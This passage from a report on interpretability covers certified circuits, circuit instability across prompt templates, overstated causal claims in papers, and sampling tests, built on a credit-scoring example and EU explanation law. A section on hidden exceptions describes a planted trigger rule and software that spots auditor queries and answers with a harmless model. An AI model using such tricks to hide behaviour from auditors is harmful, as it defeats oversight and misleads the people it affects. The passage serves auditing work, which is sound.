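Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a method in February 2026 that proves a circuit matches the full network over a continuous range. It offers two guarantees:

- *Input robustness* means that the outputs of the circuit and the network differ by at most a tolerance δ for every input within a set distance of given reference inputs. Everything outside the circuit stays at fixed values.
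- *Patching robustness* means that the outputs at the reference inputs differ by at most δ, whichever values the excluded components take from a given region of inputs.

To establish either guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network and treat the pair as one larger network. They then use neural network verification software to try to prove that the outputs of the circuit and the full network never differ by more than δ. The search starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it. A successful proof rules out every exception in the region, including narrow ones that certificates for input explanations can miss when they rely on random queries.

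The experiments used small image classifiers. Certified circuits always meet the criteria by construction. The table shows how often circuits from ordinary methods, which check only sampled inputs or set excluded components to zero, met the same criteria.

| Images | Ordinary circuits with input robustness | Ordinary circuits with patching robustness | Average time to certify a circuit (inputs, patching) |
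|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 58.0% | 10 minutes, 12 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 46.4% | 50 minutes, 90 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 38.0% | 17 minutes, 48 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 57.1% | 3 minutes, 3 minutes |

Ordinary methods took less than a second. The certified circuits were similar in size to the ordinary ones. For CIFAR-10, for example, circuits with input robustness averaged 19 components, compared with 16 for ordinary circuits.

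Hadad and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, adding components to a certified circuit never breaks the guarantee. The search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking the guarantee. A smaller circuit made of different components may still exist, so the guarantee doesn't show that the network has only one mechanism.

The proofs cover small changes around particular images, and current verification software can't handle the largest models. Similar proofs for prompts usually wouldn't cover rephrasing either, because a reworded prompt has different tokens and often a different length, which would usually put it outside any small region around the original.

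### One task or several

One plausible reading of template dependence is that the model has no single mechanism for the task. Wu and colleagues favour this view, reasoning that a person could handle all the sentences with one rule, so a model that uses several circuits has redundant algorithms. They argue that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task, because no one can test every possible template.

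To see whether training could make a model use one circuit, Wu and colleagues also examined coding models that other researchers had trained to have few non-zero weights. On a task about closing quotation marks, reducing the non-zero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the overlap between templates from 0.31 to 0.34. Overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the model may simply have been reusing components for more purposes.

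Researchers may instead have defined the task too coarsely. "Subject-verb agreement" includes sentences where the verb agrees with the nearest noun and others where it agrees with a more distant one. These may require different operations, just as we need a separate claim about loan length for each loan type. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Every task would then have one circuit by definition, so this approach is useful only if researchers can predict which circuit a new prompt will engage.

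If circuits still differed between prompts that require the same operation and have the same contrast in the same place, the better explanation would be that the model uses several mechanisms. Removing each circuit should then impair the model on that circuit's prompts but not on the others. The clusters in Pythia-160M suggest several mechanisms, because changing "While" to "Then" doesn't change who receives the gift. The better explanation would be that the task was defined too coarsely if dividing prompts by the required operation produced high overlap between circuits within each class, and circuits transferred to new templates in the same class. The two clusters in GPT-2 small are consistent with either explanation. The position of the recipient's name is a real difference in structure, but one rule, to output the name that isn't repeated, works for both orders.

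Low overlap is not enough to support either reading, because resampling and the choice of method can also produce it. Feldhus and colleagues found another possible cause in their larger models. The circuits used mostly the same components, but their top edges changed between splits of the same data, apparently because the model had several equivalent routes. Testing each circuit on the other group's prompts would help distinguish interchangeable routes from different mechanisms.

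The near-zero overlap comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and we can't assume a similar figure for current models. Evidence from larger models is mixed. Méloux and colleagues found circuits less stable in Llama models with a billion parameters than in GPT-2 small, while the judging models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, tolerated reworded instructions fairly well. Nearly all these experiments measured the choice of a single token or a very short answer, but people now use models for work that runs to thousands of tokens. An engineer who wants to steer a current model through a circuit would have to test the circuit in that model, on templates that weren't used to find it.

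## Testing a claim of stable effect

Researchers who find a circuit on a few sentence templates may go on to describe how the model handles grammar in general, and a lender who has checked one applicant may describe what matters to everyone's score. Joshi and colleagues analyse such overstatements using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels:

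- *Association*: Do two things go together in the data? For example, do applicants with longer loans have higher scores?
- *Intervention*: What happens on average when someone changes one of them? For example, how would the average score change if every loan were 0.1 longer?
- *Counterfactual*: What would have happened in one particular case? For example, what would the refused applicant have scored with a loan 0.1 longer?

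Evidence at one level isn't enough to answer a question at a higher level. If secured borrowers tended to take longer loans, scores in the lender's files would rise with loan length. But if half the loans were secured, making every loan 0.1 longer would not change the average score.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely impossible to verify at present. In the credit model, such claims are the easiest to check, because one more run shows that the refused applicant would have scored 0.44. That answer is certain but covers only one applicant, so the level of a claim is separate from its scope.

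Joshi and colleagues list seven common gaps between claims and evidence, including the step from local sensitivity to a "global causal role". To close this gap, they recommend choosing a set of interventions, averaging the effect over a stated population, and checking whether the result depends on the choice of intervention and baseline. The average alone is not enough, as the zero average for loan length shows.

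### How often claims go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models, comparing the level of claim that each paper's method could support with the level that its wording implied. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% implied a higher level than the method supported (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these were one level too high, typically when researchers had used activation patching and then wrote of "the circuit", which implies that there is only one. Another 12.4% were two levels too high. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement.

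These figures depend heavily on how one reads a few common verbs. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original coding under human supervision. When seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, coded the same claims from fixed instructions, they found gaps in 34% to 66% of them. Their agreement on the level of a claim was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the target of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The coding rules also classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while a checklist in the same paper classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association.

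Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were true. Their score also doesn't account for scope. If a paper tested one prompt template and claimed an average effect over all templates, it would have no gap between evidence and claim, because both are about interventions. The study therefore doesn't show how often researchers mistake a local sensitivity for a stable effect.

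Some interpretability researchers think practical success matters more than such distinctions. They propose judging methods by their results on test tasks that stand in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there but fail at the real goal. They cite edits to language models that stop working when someone rewords the prompt. Similarly, a broker who handles only secured loans could rely for years on the claim that longer loans raise scores, then give bad advice to a client with an unsecured loan.

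This reply is convincing when conditions change, but less so when the broker can directly test the claim on unsecured applications. Joshi and colleagues would instead establish which quantities the evidence can determine under stated assumptions, though someone still has to check those assumptions. They accept that practical success may be enough for exploratory work.

### A test procedure

An analyst who can query a model can test a claim of stable effect as follows.

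1. State the estimand, including the output, the feature, the changes to make and the population of inputs.
2. Draw inputs at random from that population, and run the model on each one before and after the change.
3. Repeat this with changes of several sizes.
4. Report how often the effect has the claimed sign, how much it varies, and the largest exceptions.
5. Search for conditions that separate inputs with different effects.
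6. Test the revised claim on new inputs that played no part in the search.
7. Run the same analysis on a random control.

The second step varies the background, and the third varies the intervention. A test needs both steps, because if an analyst only raises account age from 0.505 to 0.509, its effect looks as dependable as that of income.

The control shows how large a result can arise by chance. For an internal feature of a language model, the control could be a random direction of the same length, because a large enough edit in almost any direction may disrupt the output. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that even random structure can score highly when an automated method rates how well a description fits a feature.

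In the credit model, a column of coin tosses is a useful control for the fifth step. With 300 applicants, splitting on that column would remove, on average, about 0.3% of the variance in the loan-length effect. The best of 100 such columns would typically remove 2% to 3%, while loan type removes all of the variance.

### Direct queries instead of attribution scores

Scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at how a model behaves nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues show that direct queries can do better once the analyst has fixed the question. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the analyst knows that the output changes by at most L per unit. The analyst tries n random values within the range and reports an effect if any of them changes the output. This test never reports an effect that isn't there,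 and it detects a real one with

probability = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n.

A triangular spike of height ε whose sides have slope L takes up a fraction 2ε/(L·δ) of the range. For the account-age spike and the full range from 0 to 1, this fraction is 0.2/10, or 2%. For someone with an account age of 0, the probability that at least one of n random values lands in the spike is 1 − 0.98^n.

Queries test this claim better than attribution scores do because they measure the quantity in question, so more queries bring the analyst closer to the answer. An attribution score combines that quantity with the model's behaviour elsewhere, and calculating the score more precisely doesn't separate the two.

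Direct queries can also require fewer model runs. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, 20 runs were enough to establish the correct answer for one feature. They used 500 samples of feature sets and 100 reference cases for SHAP on tabular data, which could require up to 50,000 runs per input. The comparison favors direct queries because those 20 runs also defined the correct answer, but an analyst who knows the question can always measure the answer this way.

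The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features change together. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 queries to detect an effect more than 90% of the time. An analyst with no particular question also has no way to decide which changes to try. Attribution scores or gradients may then point to features to test, as they did with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

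### How many inputs to sample

If a pattern affects a share p of the population, the chance that n random inputs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The account-age band covers 2% of inputs, so the chance that 100 random applicants all miss it is 13%. It takes 149 applicants to bring that chance below 5%.

The same formula shows what a clean result means. If n random inputs contain no exceptions, the largest share of exceptions still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

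1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a sample of 300 inputs contains no exceptions, up to about 1% of the population could still be exceptions. With one exception in the sample, that limit rises to about 1.6%. Finding very rare exceptions requires impractically large samples. The refusal rule for incomes and loan lengths of at most 0.5 has one exception in about 1.8 million, so an analyst would have to sample about 5.4 million people who meet its conditions to have a 95% chance of finding one.

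The analyst has to define an exception before looking at the results, for instance as an effect with the wrong sign or one that differs from the claimed size by more than a tenth. Each limit also applies only to the population and the change that the analyst tested, so finding no exceptions for increases of 0.01 gives no information about increases of 0.1.

### Results for income, loan length and account age

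Suppose the analyst raises each feature by 0.01 and then by 0.1, leaving out applicants whose new value would exceed 1. The table gives the results for the whole population.

| Feature and increase | Score rises | Score falls | No change | Standard deviation of the change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | +0.003 |
| Income, 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | +0.03 |
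| Loan length, 0.01 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.004 | ±0.004 |
| Loan length, 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.04 | ±0.04 |
| Account age, 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 0.010 | ±0.1 |
| Account age, 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 95.6% | 0.012 | ±0.1 |

Making the increase ten times as large multiplies the effects of income and loan length by ten, but the largest effect of account age stays at 0.1. A test that used only one size of increase would miss this difference.

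For income, a sample of 300 applicants would contain no exceptions at either size. The analyst could then claim, with 95% confidence, that raising income by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the score of at least 99% of applicants who have room for the increase. A claim about approvals rather than scores would need its own test.

For loan length, about half of the first 300 scores would rise and half would fall. The search would find that loan type separates the two groups. In a new sample of 300, about 150 applicants would have each type of loan, and the effect would have the same sign and size throughout each group. The analyst could then claim that making the loan 0.1 longer adds 0.04 to the score if the loan is secured and subtracts 0.04 if it is unsecured. With only about 150 applicants tested per group, up to 2% of applicants with each loan type could still be exceptions.

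Increasing account age by 0.1 would leave about 287 of the 300 scores unchanged, raise about seven and lower about seven. A search could find that scores rise for people whose account age starts between 0.40 and 0.42 and fall for those who start between 0.50 and 0.52. Data from new applicants would confirm this pattern, but only for increases of 0.1. With an increase of 0.2, scores would instead rise for people who start between 0.30 and 0.32. The data support the general claim that account age makes no difference to most people's scores and changes a few by up to 0.1 in either direction.

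After testing closely spaced account ages for the refused applicant while holding everything else fixed, the analyst can separately claim that only values from about 0.509 to 0.511 would have led to approval.

### Recording the scope of a result

Joshi and colleagues offer a seven-item checklist for recording such results. The items are the estimand, the level of the evidence, the level of the claim, whether the evidence reaches that level, the alternatives that remain, the conditions the researcher varied, and the cases to which the claim applies. None of them covers the spread of the effect or the worst exception. An analyst could therefore complete the checklist accurately for the average effect of loan length, which is zero, without mentioning that half the scores rise and half fall.

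Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind attribution scores, such as the reference, what it means for a feature to be absent and which nearby inputs the method samples. Reporting these choices lets another analyst reproduce the score, but even a fully documented SHAP score doesn't show whether the effect is stable.

### Rare and hidden exceptions

Random sampling is even less useful for finding exceptions that someone has hidden deliberately. Suppose a developer adds a rule that approves any application whose recorded income has nine particular digits after the decimal point. Anyone who knew the digits could use the rule every time, but it would affect only about one random application in a billion. An auditor would therefore need about three billion random queries for a 95% chance of finding it.

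A dishonest lender could also try to recognize the auditor's queries. If a test combines values that never occur together in real applications, the lender's software could detect this and return the output of a harmless model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), the first version of a paper on informative explanations, cites several demonstrations that a malicious provider can manipulate local explanations. Auditors can make their queries harder to recognize by basing them on slightly altered real applications, but they can't be sure the lender will treat those queries like any others.

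If the auditor knows a limit on how fast the output can change, evenly spaced queries are better than random ones. With a maximum slope of 10, a spike of height 0.1 must be at least 0.02 wide, so at least one of 52 evenly spaced account ages from 0 to 1 is certain to fall inside it. With 51 values, the spacing would be exactly 0.02, and the test would miss the credit model's spike, which lies between the neighbouring test values 0.50 and 0.52.

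This works well for one feature when the other features are held fixed. Varying income, loan length and account age together at the same spacing would take 140,608 queries for each type of loan. Without a limit on the rate of change, no finite number of queries can rule out every exception. Without one, the auditor would need access to the code or the network's weights, and a proof that covers the whole region, like the proofs for small image classifiers.

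### What European law asks for

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court held that a person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. It accepted that stating how different data would have changed the result could be one sufficient way to provide this explanation.

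A true variation can still give a poor idea of the procedure, as an account age of 0.509 does. A lender could explain both in a short notice to the refused applicant:

> Your score was 0.40, and approval requires 0.44. Higher income always raises the score, and an income of 0.634 would have been enough with your other details unchanged. Because your loan is secured, a longer loan also raises the score, and a length of 0.6 would have been enough. Account age affects the score only between 0.50 and 0.52. Yours added 0.05, and a value between 0.509 and 0.511 would have brought approval.

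The notice gives variations that would have changed the result and says how far each effect extends, without setting out the full formula.

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation in Article 86, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form. The right covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must clearly explain the system's role in the decision-making and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't mention variations in the data. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most for decisions that the GDPR right doesn't cover, such as some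 that people make with the help of a model's output.

Neither text expressly requires a lender to show that a feature affects other applicants in the same way. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanation methods could satisfy Article 86, because these methods convey so little about complex models. Their conclusion follows if a "meaningful" explanation has to help people predict the model's other outputs. But the article refers to the main elements of "the decision taken", which supports a narrower reading. Even on that reading, naming account age as a main element without mentioning the narrow band would mislead the applicant.

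Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) left that date and Article 86 unchanged but postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses Article 86 covers. *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (Loring, Ramsden and Lee, 2026) lists creditworthiness assessment among the postponed uses.

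The practical effect of Article 86 is uncertain until then, because the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. For most high-risk systems already in use before December 2027, the amended Act also covers operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. An applicant refused today by a lender's automated decision would therefore have a firmer basis for a claim under the GDPR, which doesn't depend on these dates.
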